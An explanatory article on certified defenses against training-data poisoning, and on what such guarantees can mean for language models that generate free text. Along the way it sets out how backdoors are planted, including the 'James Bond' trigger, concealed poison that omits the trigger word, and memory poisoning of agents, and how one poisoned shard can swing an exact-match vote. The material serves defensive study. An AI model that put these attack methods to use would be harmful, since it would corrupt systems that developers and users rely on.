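# What a poisoning robustness guarantee can mean for open-ended language generation

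## What does a poisoning certificate promise for a classifier, and why does free text break it?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters some of a model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out that much training data comes from anonymous, unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can put corrupted material online and wait for a data-collecting program to pick it up.

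Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, but a backdoor changes its behavior only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which the attacker supplies once the model is in use. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger is the name "James Bond", planted during a later stage of training in which a language model learns to carry out written tasks. The poisoned examples taught the model to treat the name as a sign of positive sentiment, and the association spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned. When the model had to detect toxic language, it labeled abusive messages "not toxic" if they mentioned James Bond. A variant of the attack trained the model to repeat the trigger phrase. The model then tended to output nonsense, such as single characters, on arbitrary tasks when the input contained the name.

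Such poison is hard to find by inspection. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) had already planted the James Bond trigger in a sentiment classifier, using poisoned examples that do not contain the name, such as "J flows brilliant is great". A developer who searches the data for the trigger will therefore find nothing, and ordinary testing also misses the attack because accuracy on other inputs stays the same. The same paper made a language model write negative sentences whenever the prompt mentioned "Apple iPhone".

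Many defenses look for suspicious examples or try to dilute their effect, and attackers adapt. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, compare this history to a game of cat and mouse. A certificate is meant to stop this cycle within stated limits. It is a proof that no attacker who inserts or deletes at most k training examples can change a stated property of the output, whatever those examples contain. The number k is the poisoning budget.

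### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) built the standard construction, *Deep Partition Aggregation*, for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. It has four steps.

1. Fix a number of shards, S. Apply a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number) to each training example, divide the result by S, and use the remainder to pick the example's shard.
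2. Train one model on each shard, with no access to the rest of the data. These are the shard models.
3. Give a new input to all S shard models. Each returns a label, which counts as one vote.
4. Output the label with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the label that comes first in the list.

For images, Levine and Feizi's hash was just the sum of the pixel values. Such a simple hash is enough because the proof requires only that an example's shard depend on that example and nothing else. If the defender instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, inserting one poisoned example at the front would move every later example to the next shard, changing the training data of every model.

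Training must also be deterministic, so that the same shard always yields the same model. Neural networks normally start from random weights and process their examples in random order. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard and set the random seed from the shard's number. Otherwise, a model trained on a shard the attacker never touched could vote differently after retraining, and the proof would fail at its first step.

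To prove this, let v₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and v₂ the number for the runner-up, and suppose the margin v₁ − v₂ is at least 2k + 1. The attacker inserts or deletes k examples. Each change reaches exactly one shard, so at most k shard models change their votes. A changed vote reduces the margin most when it moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two. After k such moves, the margin is still at least 2k + 1 − 2k = 1, so the winner still leads. Every other label started with no more votes than the runner-up, so none of them can overtake the winner either.

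The certified radius for a given input is the largest k for which this works. Levine and Feizi's theorem is slightly stronger because it accounts for ties. If the tie-breaking rule favors the winner, a margin of 2k is enough.

### What the attacker may do, and what the proof assumes

The budget measures the number of examples that appear in either the clean or the poisoned training set but not both, known as the size of their symmetric difference. Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change. Altering an example, even by flipping its label, counts as two, because it deletes the original and inserts a new example. The original and its replacement may well hash to different shards.

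The attacker can make any changes within that budget. The inserted examples can be gibberish, and their labels can be right or wrong. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model architecture, the dataset, the training order and the training settings. An attacker who knows the hash function can also adjust each poisoned example until it lands in a chosen shard. None of this weakens the guarantee, because the proof already allows for k changes that land in the k worst shards.

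The proof also allows for a stronger, less realistic attack, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control over its shard's vote. One strange image among a thousand rarely has that much power over a neural network, so flipping an output probably takes more poisoned examples than the certificate indicates, perhaps many more. A useful consequence of the assumption is that ten thousand poisoned examples in the same shard do no more harm than one, because the shard has only one vote.

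The defender can compute the certificate from a dataset that may already be poisoned. A margin of 2k + 1 in the trained ensemble guarantees the same output for every training set within k insertions and deletions of the one used. Symmetric difference is the same in both directions, so if the attacker made at most k insertions and deletions, the clean dataset is one of those training sets, and training on it would have produced the same output.

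A certified prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate protects the clean ensemble's decisions, including its mistakes. Papers in the field therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble both labels correctly and certifies at a given budget.

### Eleven models and a question about bleach

Suppose S = 11 and a classifier labels household advice as "safe" or "unsafe". Given a suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia, eight shard models vote "unsafe" and three vote "safe", perhaps because their shards held too little chemistry. The margin is 8 − 3 = 5, which equals 2k + 1 for k = 2. If an attacker flips two votes, "unsafe" still wins 6 to 5, but flipping three would make it 5 to 6 and change the label. The certified radius is therefore 2, which means the label stays the same after any two insertions, any two deletions, or the alteration of one existing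 example.

With 11 shards, the radius can be at most 5, even if the vote is unanimous. In general, the maximum is about S/2. More shards raise this maximum but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on two sets of small images, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images of everyday objects and animals).

| Dataset | Shards (S) | Average accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Budget at which half of the test images are correct and certified |
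|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The method does very well on MNIST, where the vote is right 93% of the time even though each of the 3,000 shards holds only about 20 digits and half of the individual answers are wrong. The vote succeeds because the errors are spread over many labels while the correct answers all fall on one. CIFAR-10 is harder. Moving from 50 to 250 shards raises the largest possible certified radius from 25 to 125 but lowers the typical one from 9 to 5, because the certificate depends on agreement between models trained on different data, and the weaker models agree less often. With 1,000 shards the vote is right on fewer than half of the images, so no budget qualifies for the last column.

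Two refinements certify larger radii from much the same votes. Finite Aggregation, introduced in Wang, Levine and Feizi's *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), trains several times as many models on overlapping subsets, so each example helps train several of them. The models that one poisoned example reaches will rarely all have been voting for the winner, so the worst case is less severe. The run-off election of Rezaei and colleagues adds a second round in which every model picks between the two leading labels according to its internal scores, so models that first voted for other labels still affect the result. In the bleach example, a run-off would change nothing because there are only two labels.

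### How a language model writes

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, while a language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system then picks one and adds it to the text, which the model uses to compute the next probabilities. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

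Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The system divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. Temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token.

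Even that often fails to make the output repeatable in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and everything after that point may change. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, which began to diverge around token 103. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences from changes in batch size and in the number or version of the processors.

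Engineers can fix this problem with software that always adds numbers in the same order, which made all 1,000 texts identical in the Thinking Machines test. A vote over text would need such a fix, because otherwise the result could change with server load even when the training data stayed the same. But the fix only ensures that a single model gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt. The shard models learned from different data, so no temperature setting will make them all produce the same words.

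### The same eleven models, in their own words

The eleven models are now asked whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia, and they answer in full sentences. One answer is that the mixture gives off toxic gas, another is never to do it because the fumes are dangerous, and a third is to use one product at a time. Eight answers amount to "no" and three to "yes", as before, but all eleven are different strings of characters. Each string therefore gets one vote, the margin is 1 − 1 = 0, and nothing is certified.

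The margin disappears here because a voting certificate counts only identical outputs as agreement. No data has been poisoned, the models agree exactly as much as they did in the labeling task, and the proof still holds, since it applies to any set of possible outputs. Ghitu and Wicker point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and answers of about 100 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, a number with roughly 470 digits. When shard models vote on complete texts, their votes spread across these outputs. Even if two models had a 95% chance of choosing the same token at every step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they produced identical 100-token answers would be about 0.6%.

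Self-consistency, another use of voting, has the same problem. One model answers a question many times, and the system keeps the most frequent final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that using 40 attempts raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. This works because the vote ignores the reasoning and compares only the final answer, usually a number. Even so, *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that 1/√3 and √3/3 count as different votes until a symbolic checker recognizes them as equal. Summaries, code and free-form reasoning usually have no such checker, and *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) calls exact-match voting insufficient for them.

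Losing the margin breaks the proof and also makes the vote itself easier to manipulate. Suppose the attacker poisons one of the eight shards whose models answered "no", and makes that model repeat, word for word, the sentence of a model that already answered "yes". That sentence now has two votes and every other sentence has at most one, so the system tells the user that mixing bleach with ammonia is fine, although seven of the eleven models still advise against it. One poisoned example is enough to change the answer, whereas the same ensemble could withstand two when the models voted with labels.

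The certified radius is still zero with a run-off, because if a sentence has only one vote, an attacker can knock it out of the first round by changing the one model that produced it.

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where the attacker plants a false entry in an AI agent's stored memory instead of poisoning its training data. The system answers each question five times, each time with a random selection of memories, and takes a vote. Answers based on the false entry tend to repeat the same claim, while honest answers vary in wording, so two matching false answers can beat three honest ones. Sharma calls this the "consistent minority effect" and bounds how often honest answers will match by chance. The expected number of matching pairs is at most the number of pairs times the probability of the most likely wording. For eight honest answers, if the most likely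 wording has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bound is 28 × 0.001, or about 3%.

When Sharma counted identical strings among the answers to 15 questions about company policy, the attacker's claim won 93.3% of the time. Sharma then had a language model label each of the same answers "correct", "malicious" or "neither" and counted the labels instead, which cut the attacker's share to 13.3%. That figure was low by luck, since the rate with label counting was 37.8% over 450 trials. Sharma did not repeat the string count at that scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the counting rule caused all of the gap on the 15 questions, because both counts used the same five answers to each question.

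## What must a guarantee about generated text specify?

A figure such as "certified against nine poisoned examples" means little for generated text until the developer has fixed four things:

1. which training data the attacker may poison, and how much of it
2. which prompts the guarantee covers
3. which property of the output it protects
4. whether it holds with certainty or with a stated probability

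### The data an attacker can reach

Certified radii are much larger when the attacker has fewer options. Levine and Feizi also built a version of their method for an attacker who can change labels but cannot add, remove or alter images. Because the images can be trusted, every shard model can learn from all of them, and only the labels need to be split into shards. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against 124 changed labels, compared with 5 insertions or deletions in the general case. The vote's accuracy rose from 56% to 90%. But this certificate does not cover even one inserted image, because that image would reach every model.

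Language models are trained in stages, and a guarantee for one stage does not cover the others. When Ghitu and Wicker tested models trained to be helpful and harmless, they certified only against poisoning of the preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. However large its radius, the certificate would not cover an attacker who had poisoned the web text used in an earlier stage.

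A guarantee must also specify the unit of its poisoning budget. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) study a setting where many users train a shared model without handing over their data. They measure the budget in corrupted users in some theorems and in corrupted examples in others. A corrupted user can alter all of their own data and the update they send to the shared model, so a budget of one user may allow thousands of bad examples.

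### The prompts it covers

Deep Partition Aggregation certifies each input separately. Levine and Feizi contrast this with older results that bound a classifier's average accuracy after poisoning, assuming that test inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. That average can stay high even when the attacker controls the answer to the one prompt they care about.

Certifying prompts separately makes the overall percentages pessimistic. If 90% of prompts have a certified radius of at least 5, no poisoning with five changes can affect any of that 90%. The other 10% are all counted as vulnerable, although the attacker might need different poison for each one. Ghitu and Wicker partly correct this with collective certificates, which give the attacker a single budget for a whole batch of prompts.

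A guarantee can also cover every possible prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents one for chatbots that should stay on a single topic, such as health advice. Whatever the user types, the probability of any particular off-topic answer stays below a limit. The method adds a small second model, which is trained only with on-topic text and does not receive the user's prompt. The system releases an answer from the main model only if the small model's probability for that answer is not too far below the main model's. After several failed attempts, the system abstains.

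A user can manipulate the main model, but not the small one, with a strange prompt. However, someone who poisoned the small model's training data could raise the probability it gives to an off-topic answer, which would also raise the limit. So a guarantee that holds for every prompt may offer no protection against poisoned training data.

### Certainty or probability

Voting among deterministic shard models gives a deterministic guarantee. In bagging, a related method, each model trains on a random sample of the data, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the resulting bounds as probabilistic. A developer can train only a limited number of models, so the vote is an estimate and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

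Xie and colleagues instead add random noise to the training process. They certify the label with the highest average confidence across all the models this process could produce. A developer normally runs the process once, and the resulting model may predict a different label.

If the system samples its answers, the guarantee can limit the probability of a bad answer to each request. Emde and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how often a bad answer is acceptable. At 10 requests a second, allowing one off-topic answer a year requires a probability of about one in a billion. But their certificate applies the limit to each off-topic answer separately. A million different off-topic answers, each with a probability of one in a billion, would add up to one bad answer per thousand requests, or one every 100 seconds. Summing the limits over all off-topic answers would bound the total, but Emde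 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list them all, so they check the limit on a finite sample.

An exact guarantee is still possible for sampled text if the developer fixes the randomness in advance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a random seed with each request, so the same request gives the same text even at temperatures above 0. The software runs about 34% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% Thinking Machines reported for its own version. A guarantee of "the same text" then means the text that the clean system would have produced with that seed.

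### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two properties that a guarantee might protect. Let D be the clean training set, and let F(D, x) be the text that the system produces for prompt x after training on D. Both definitions cover every training set D′ that differs from D by at most k insertions and deletions.

- **Stability:** F(D′, x) = F(D, x) for every such D′. No token changes.
- **Validity:** F(D′, x) is outside U for every such D′, where U is the harmful set, a set of outputs that the developer names in advance.

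They illustrate stability with a chemical protocol. In the original, the chemist adds 2.3 g of CuSO₄ and heats the solution to 60 °C. The altered version changes these to 2.2 g of CuSO₃ and 59 °C. The two versions look almost the same, but any of these differences could matter, so the whole text needs protection.

To explain validity, they compare two pieces of cleaning advice. One begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The difference in the first word is harmless. If poisoning changed the first word from "You" to "To" but the system still gave the safe advice, stability would fail but validity would hold.

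With only two labels, the properties usually coincide. If the clean classifier labels the ammonia advice "unsafe" and U contains only "safe", then staying out of U means answering "unsafe", as the clean classifier does. The exception is a classifier that answers "safe" even without poison, since that answer may be stable but is already in U.

With three labels, the certified radii for stability and validity can differ. Suppose six shard models vote "unsafe", five vote "unsure" and none vote "safe". One poisoned example can move a vote from "unsafe" to "unsure" and change the result, so the certified radius for stability is 0. To make "safe" win, the attacker must take votes from both leading labels. If ties go against "safe", this takes five changes, which leave three votes for "unsafe", three for "unsure" and five for "safe". The certified radius for validity is therefore 4. Free text has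 many harmless alternatives, so the gap can be much wider.

The choice of U can also make validity nearly as strict as stability. Ghitu and Wicker tested AI agents that call external tools, and treated every valid tool call other than the original as harmful. Validity then permits little except the original call.

Xie and colleagues found that even for classifiers, protecting the prediction and limiting a particular attack can require different training. They certified both that poison would not change the predicted label and that it could improve the attacker's results only by a limited amount. More privacy always tightened the limit on the attack, but past a certain point it weakened the certificate for the label. This was probably because the added noise made the model less accurate and narrowed the gap between its top two labels.

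### Which guarantees imply which

Two properties lie between identical text and validity. A guarantee can require that the answer stay in the same semantic class, a group of differently worded answers that count as having the same meaning. Or it can protect a behavior predicate, a yes-or-no property such as "refuses" or "is toxic" that a fixed test decides.

Texts can differ in wording and still have the same meaning, so a guarantee that preserves meaning is weaker than one that preserves the exact text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" as valid answers to a question about the highest mountain. The weaker guarantee would let poisoning replace one of these answers with another.

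A guarantee that an output's meaning stays the same also guarantees the same predicate value only if the predicate gives one value to all outputs with that meaning. The test "contains the word Everest" does not, because an output that uses the mountain's Nepali name, "Sagarmatha", fails it. An automatic safety judge's verdict can also change when the meaning stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as bullet lists, news reports and stories. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same safety labels as before, but the judges' verdicts shifted.

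The reverse implication also fails. Neither version of the chemical protocol contains toxic language, so a toxicity test gives both the same value even though they describe different procedures.

A language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on identical text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four judges had baseline rates of nondeterminism at temperature 0 ranging from 0.7% for Claude-Haiku to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. A certificate that depends on a judge therefore requires a deterministic judge.

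For sampled answers, a guarantee can limit how far poisoning moves the whole distribution of outputs. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The outputs that satisfy a predicate, such as being a refusal or containing toxic language, form such a set. If the distance is at most 0.05, poisoning can therefore change the probability of satisfying any predicate by at most 0.05.

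A bound on one predicate, however, does not bound the distance. Poisoning could replace 2.3 g with 2.2 g in every answer, which would leave the probability of toxic language at zero but raise the distance to its maximum of 1. Bounding every possible predicate would be equivalent to bounding the distance, since any set of outputs defines a predicate, but a short list of named behaviors covers only a few of them.

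For rare harms, the type of bound makes a large difference. Suppose the clean system gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A total variation bound of 0.05 would let poisoning raise that rate to about 5%. A guarantee that no set of outputs can become more than twice as likely would keep the rate to at most two in a million. Differential privacy, as Xie and colleagues define it, combines a multiplying factor with a small added allowance. Emde and colleagues bound a ratio with no added allowance, and they show that this bound implies their limits on individual answers.

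### The same as before, or harmless?

Stability is a relative guarantee because it compares the poisoned system with the clean one. Guarantees that preserve the semantic class or predicate value, or limit the change in a distribution, are relative too. Like a classifier's certificate, they preserve the clean system's mistakes. If the clean ensemble already recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, a stability certificate guarantees that poisoning within the budget will not remove that advice. In Ghitu and Wicker's test with agents, the ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, so certificates that its choice will not change can also preserve wrong calls.

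Validity is absolute because it requires the output to stay out of U whatever the clean system would have done. Xiang and colleagues use another absolute guarantee for systems that answer questions from retrieved web pages, which is a minimum score for the answer, measured against a reference answer. The attacker writes some of the retrieved passages but does not touch the training data. Their evaluation focused on small attacks, such as one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the defense answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certificate of correctness for 38%. Computing such a certificate requires a reference answer, which a developer has during testing but not when a user asks something new.

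A developer can turn a relative guarantee into an absolute one by checking that the output lies outside U. If it does and the output is stable, no poisoning within the budget can produce an output in U. Certified accuracy similarly counts only answers that are both certified and correct.

The relative guarantee is more informative about an answer that already exists. If there is a fixed test for U, the developer can run it on the answer without a certificate. But a test for harmful text would not show that the clean system would have written 2.3 g instead of 2.2 g. A validity certificate is more useful for planning. A developer who trusts today's training set can use it to find out how much poison a later version of the set could contain before the system gave a harmful answer to that prompt.

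Both properties are also easy to achieve with a useless system. A chatbot that gives the same refusal to every prompt, regardless of its training data, is stable at any budget, and it is also valid unless U contains that refusal. Ghitu and Wicker observed a mild form of this when their models voted on five tokens at a time. Later parts of the answers had larger certified radii than earlier parts because the models defaulted to stock refusals. A developer should therefore report how useful the answers are alongside the certified radius.

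## Does a certificate for one prompt also cover a hidden trigger?

A voting certificate covers the prompt the developer computes it on, even if that prompt contains a trigger, because the proof assumes nothing about the prompt's contents. A developer can compute certificates before release on a set of test prompts, or during use on each prompt as it arrives. The test prompts will usually lack the trigger, because the developer does not know what it is.

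### Checking the vote on the prompt that arrived

Suppose eleven shard models label messages "toxic" or "not toxic", and an attacker has inserted two poisoned examples to plant the James Bond trigger. Someone then sends an abusive message that mentions James Bond. Without the poison, ten models would have voted "toxic" and one "not toxic". The poison changes two of the "toxic" votes to "not toxic", so the vote is 8 to 3 for "toxic".

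The developer sees only this 8–3 vote, which has a certified radius of 2, as in the bleach example. Deleting the two poisoned examples would restore the clean training set, and two deletions are within that radius, so the clean ensemble would also have answered "toxic". The developer can conclude this without knowing the trigger, finding the poisoned examples or training the clean ensemble, as long as the attacker made at most two changes.

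An attack larger than the certified radius can produce a wrong answer that still has a certificate. Suppose the clean ensemble would call a milder message about James Bond "toxic" by 7 votes to 4. Four poisoned examples, each flipping a different shard's vote, make the system answer "not toxic" by 8 votes to 3, with a certified radius of 2. The certificate is correct, since no two changes to the poisoned training set would alter the label, but the attacker made four changes to the clean set. Whenever k changes are enough to flip an answer, the flipped answer has a radius below k, because a radius of k would include the clean training set, which gives a different answer. The developer therefore has to choose a budget in advance and make the system abstain on any prompt with a smaller radius. With a budget of four, the required margin is 9 votes, so the system would abstain here because the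 margin is only 5.

An attacker can also exploit abstention. For an answer to keep a margin of 2k + 1 after k shard models switch sides, the clean margin must be at least 4k + 1. For k = 2 that is 9, which is exactly the margin of the 10–1 vote. If the clean vote had been 9–2, two poisoned examples could have made the system abstain on that message.

### Why a test set misses the trigger

The ensemble with four poisoned examples may correctly label every message that does not mention James Bond. If all eleven models agree on every message in an ordinary test set, each message has a radius of 5, and the developer can truthfully report that 100% of the test set is certified against four changes. The mild message about James Bond still gets the wrong label. The certified rate covers only the prompts in the test set, and a backdoor is designed to leave those prompts unaffected. A developer can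 add suspicious phrases to the test prompts and look for low radii, but this checks only the phrases that someone thought to try.

This also resolves an apparent conflict in Ghitu and Wicker's paper. Their definitions apply to any fixed prompt, including one that contains a trigger. They treat triggers as a possible result of poisoning and do not let the attacker alter prompts separately. Yet they list triggered backdoors among the open challenges, next to attacks that use only the prompt. Their published certified rates are shares of test prompts, so they do not measure how many triggered prompts would pass. The ensemble mostly withstood the practical backdoor attacks they ran, but those tests cover only the attacks tried.

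Even at run time, the vote's certificate compares the poisoned and clean ensembles on the same prompt, including the trigger. If the trigger would also mislead a clean ensemble, the certificate guarantees only that poisoning doesn't change the misled answer. To rule this out, a guarantee has to compare the poisoned system's answer to the triggered prompt with the clean system's answer to the original prompt.

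### Certifying the training data and the input together

One way to get such a joint guarantee is to combine two existing ones. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) trains networks on separate shards and applies known methods for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's prediction. The paper tests this on image classification and malware detection.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a more general method for systems that use randomness. The attacker may insert or delete up to k training examples and change the input by a distance of up to ρ. A prediction is robust at (k, ρ) if no combination of changes within these limits alters the label.

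The method analyzes each random step separately. A step's privacy profile gives, for each multiplicative factor in the definition of differential privacy, the smallest additive term for which the definition holds. Software combines the profiles of the training procedure and the noise added to the input, and the combined profile shows how far the attacker could shift the probabilities of the two leading labels.

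For partition aggregation, we can calculate the combined profile by treating the vote as a random draw in which the system picks one of S shard models and adds random noise to the input. At most k of the S models can have changed. If the allowance for the input noise alone is δ, the allowance for both steps is k/S + (1 − k/S)δ. When the attacker cannot change the input, the condition reduces to the Deep Partition Aggregation rule, a vote margin above 2k.

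Suppose there are two labels and 100 shards, and the winning label has a probability of 90% over the random draw.

| What the attacker changes | Lowest possible probability of the winning label |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| 10 training examples | 80% |
| The input, by half the noise's standard deviation | 78% |
| Both | 69% |

The label stays above 50% in every row, so it is certified against the combined attack. The ten training examples still lower the largest certified input change from 1.28 to 1.08 standard deviations.

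The paper's experiments used 100 shards on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 on MNIST. The paper also certified DP-SGD, a training method that caps each example's influence and adds noise to every update. This certification requires training many models to estimate the label probabilities, and checking k + 1 cases, one for each way to divide k changes into insertions and deletions. All the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, so the budget does not cover poison in ImageNet.

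The permitted input changes can be very small. One MNIST experiment limited them to a distance of 0.2, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one pixel by a fifth of its range, or all 784 pixels by about 0.007 each. Adding a white three-by-three-pixel sticker to a black background changes the image by a distance of 3, fifteen times the limit. A faint pattern spread over the whole image fits this threat model much better.

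Words cannot be faint in this way. A program could add noise to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. But Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextGuard* that this gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts extra words.

### TextGuard: splitting texts by word

Pei and colleagues measure a trigger's size by how many different words it contains. A hash function assigns each word to one of several groups, so "Bond" is always in the same group. The system splits each training text into one fragment per group, gives every fragment the label of the whole text, and trains one classifier on each group's fragments. It splits a new text the same way, and each classifier votes based on the fragment from its group. The system also sorts the words within each fragment into a fixed order, so an attacker cannot use sentence structure as a trigger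 by rearranging words.

A two-word trigger affects at most two groups, both in the training data and in the new text. The usual counting argument then applies, with trigger words in place of poisoned examples, so seven groups can certify robustness to a trigger of up to three words. The count is the same whether the attacker put "James Bond" into ten training texts or ten thousand.

Pei and colleagues compared the method with Deep Partition Aggregation on sentiment (SST-2), toxic language (HSOL) and news topics (AG's News). The attacker inserted a one-word trigger into 1% or 10% of the training texts and changed their labels. The table gives certified accuracy.

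| Dataset | TextGuard, 1% poisoned | Deep Partition Aggregation, 1% poisoned | TextGuard, 10% poisoned | Deep Partition Aggregation, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| HSOL | 62% | 12% | 60% | 0% |
| AG's News | 76% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Poisoning 1% of HSOL's 5,823 training texts affects about 58 of them. To withstand that many changes, Deep Partition Aggregation needs more than 116 shards even if the vote is unanimous, which leaves about 50 texts in each shard. Three groups were enough for TextGuard, but its certified accuracy falls as the trigger gets longer. With seven groups and 10% of HSOL poisoned, it was 56% for one trigger word, 32% for two and 12% for three.

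These figures assume an attacker who can only add trigger words to existing texts, reorder them and change labels. They don't cover the concealed James Bond attack, because its poisoned examples don't contain the trigger and their words can fall into many different groups.

TextGuard's guarantee also does not cover the harm from false labels. When the attacker changes labels, the proof compares the system with one trained on the same false labels but without the trigger words. On HSOL with seven groups, raising the share of relabeled texts from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy from 76% to 39% before any trigger appeared.

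Cutting up the text can also lower accuracy, because "not" and "bad" may end up in different groups. Pei and colleagues therefore built a variant in which every classifier receives the whole new text. In one comparison on HSOL, this raised accuracy on ordinary texts from 81% to 91%. But a trigger in the new text then reaches every classifier, so the proof no longer applies.

### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing: randomizing the text and the model

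*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who poisons a pretrained model and uploads it to a public repository. A user downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. The user never sees the original training data and cannot divide it into shards, so the method sets no poisoning budget. Instead, it limits the share of the prompt's tokens that the attacker may insert, delete, replace or swap to form the trigger.

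The system adds small random changes to the model's parameters during fine-tuning, and then again to produce 20 different copies. It searches for the parts of the prompt that most affect the output when altered, since a trigger is likely to be there. It randomizes those parts more heavily than the rest, and the copies vote on a label.

The reported radius averaged 35% of the tokens on SST-2, 37% on OffensEval (offensive language) and 29% on AG's News, compared with 28%, 29% and 22% for TextGuard. However, the proof assumes that the randomized system already gives the same answer as a cleanly trained model on a prompt without a trigger, which a poisoning certificate normally has to prove. He et al. argue that this assumption holds approximately if the fine-tuning steps are small enough. Their result is therefore closer to a guarantee about edits to the prompt than to one about poisoned training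 data.

The proof also requires the search to find the trigger and the randomization to alter every token in it. If each trigger token has a 95% chance of being altered, at least one token of a five-token trigger survives 23% of the time. The paper's condition then requires the correct label to have a probability above 73%. With 14 tokens, the required probability exceeds 100%, so no vote can be certified.

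The strongest attack still succeeded 45% of the time on SST-2 against BERT-base, a small language model, and 27% of the time against the much larger Llama 3 8B. If the attack's triggers were only a word or two long, these success rates are hard to reconcile with an average radius of a third of the tokens.

### Triggers that belong in the prompt

A joint guarantee compares the triggered prompt with a similar prompt that lacks the trigger. This works when the trigger is an irrelevant addition, such as a few altered pixels or the meaningless word "cf". But many possible text triggers are part of the user's request. In the attack that made a language model write negatively about the Apple iPhone, the trigger was the subject of the prompt, so deleting it would change the request.

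A topic such as household chemistry has no fixed list of words to count, and a date can be written in many ways. Even an ordinary phrase can have too many words to certify against. One attack that Pei and colleagues ran used the five-word trigger "I watch this 3D movie", which could reach five groups. Certifying against it takes at least eleven groups, and they used at most nine.

Allowing larger edits creates a different problem, because a small edit should often change the answer. For example, replacing "ammonia" with "water" in a question about what to mix with bleach changes one word, but a system that had to give both questions the same answer would get one wrong.

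For triggers like these, the useful comparison is with the clean ensemble's answer to the same prompt, as in a run-time vote. The trigger can then be a phrase, a date or a whole topic, and the developer only has to limit the number of poisoned examples.

### From labels to text

TextGuard, Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing and the privacy-profile method all certify labels, and TextGuard would be the hardest to adapt to generated text. With TextGuard, a language model might receive only the words "safe" and "bleach" from a longer question, and it could not write a sensible reply from those. Pei and colleagues expect the loss of context to hurt tasks such as question answering, and they leave such tasks to future work. Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing would produce one answer for each of 20 altered prompts, and the answers would rarely match word for word.

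The privacy-profile method is more flexible because it needs only a fixed rule that sorts outcomes into classes. A behavior predicate is one such rule, with classes like "refuses" and "does not refuse". The developer would also have to replace the pixel noise with random changes to words and work out the privacy profile of those changes.

Even then, the certificate would only guarantee which behavior is more likely. In the example with 100 shards, the probability of a certified refusal could be as low as 69%, so a system that released one randomly drawn answer might comply with a dangerous request 31% of the time. Such a system would need a limit on the probability of complying.

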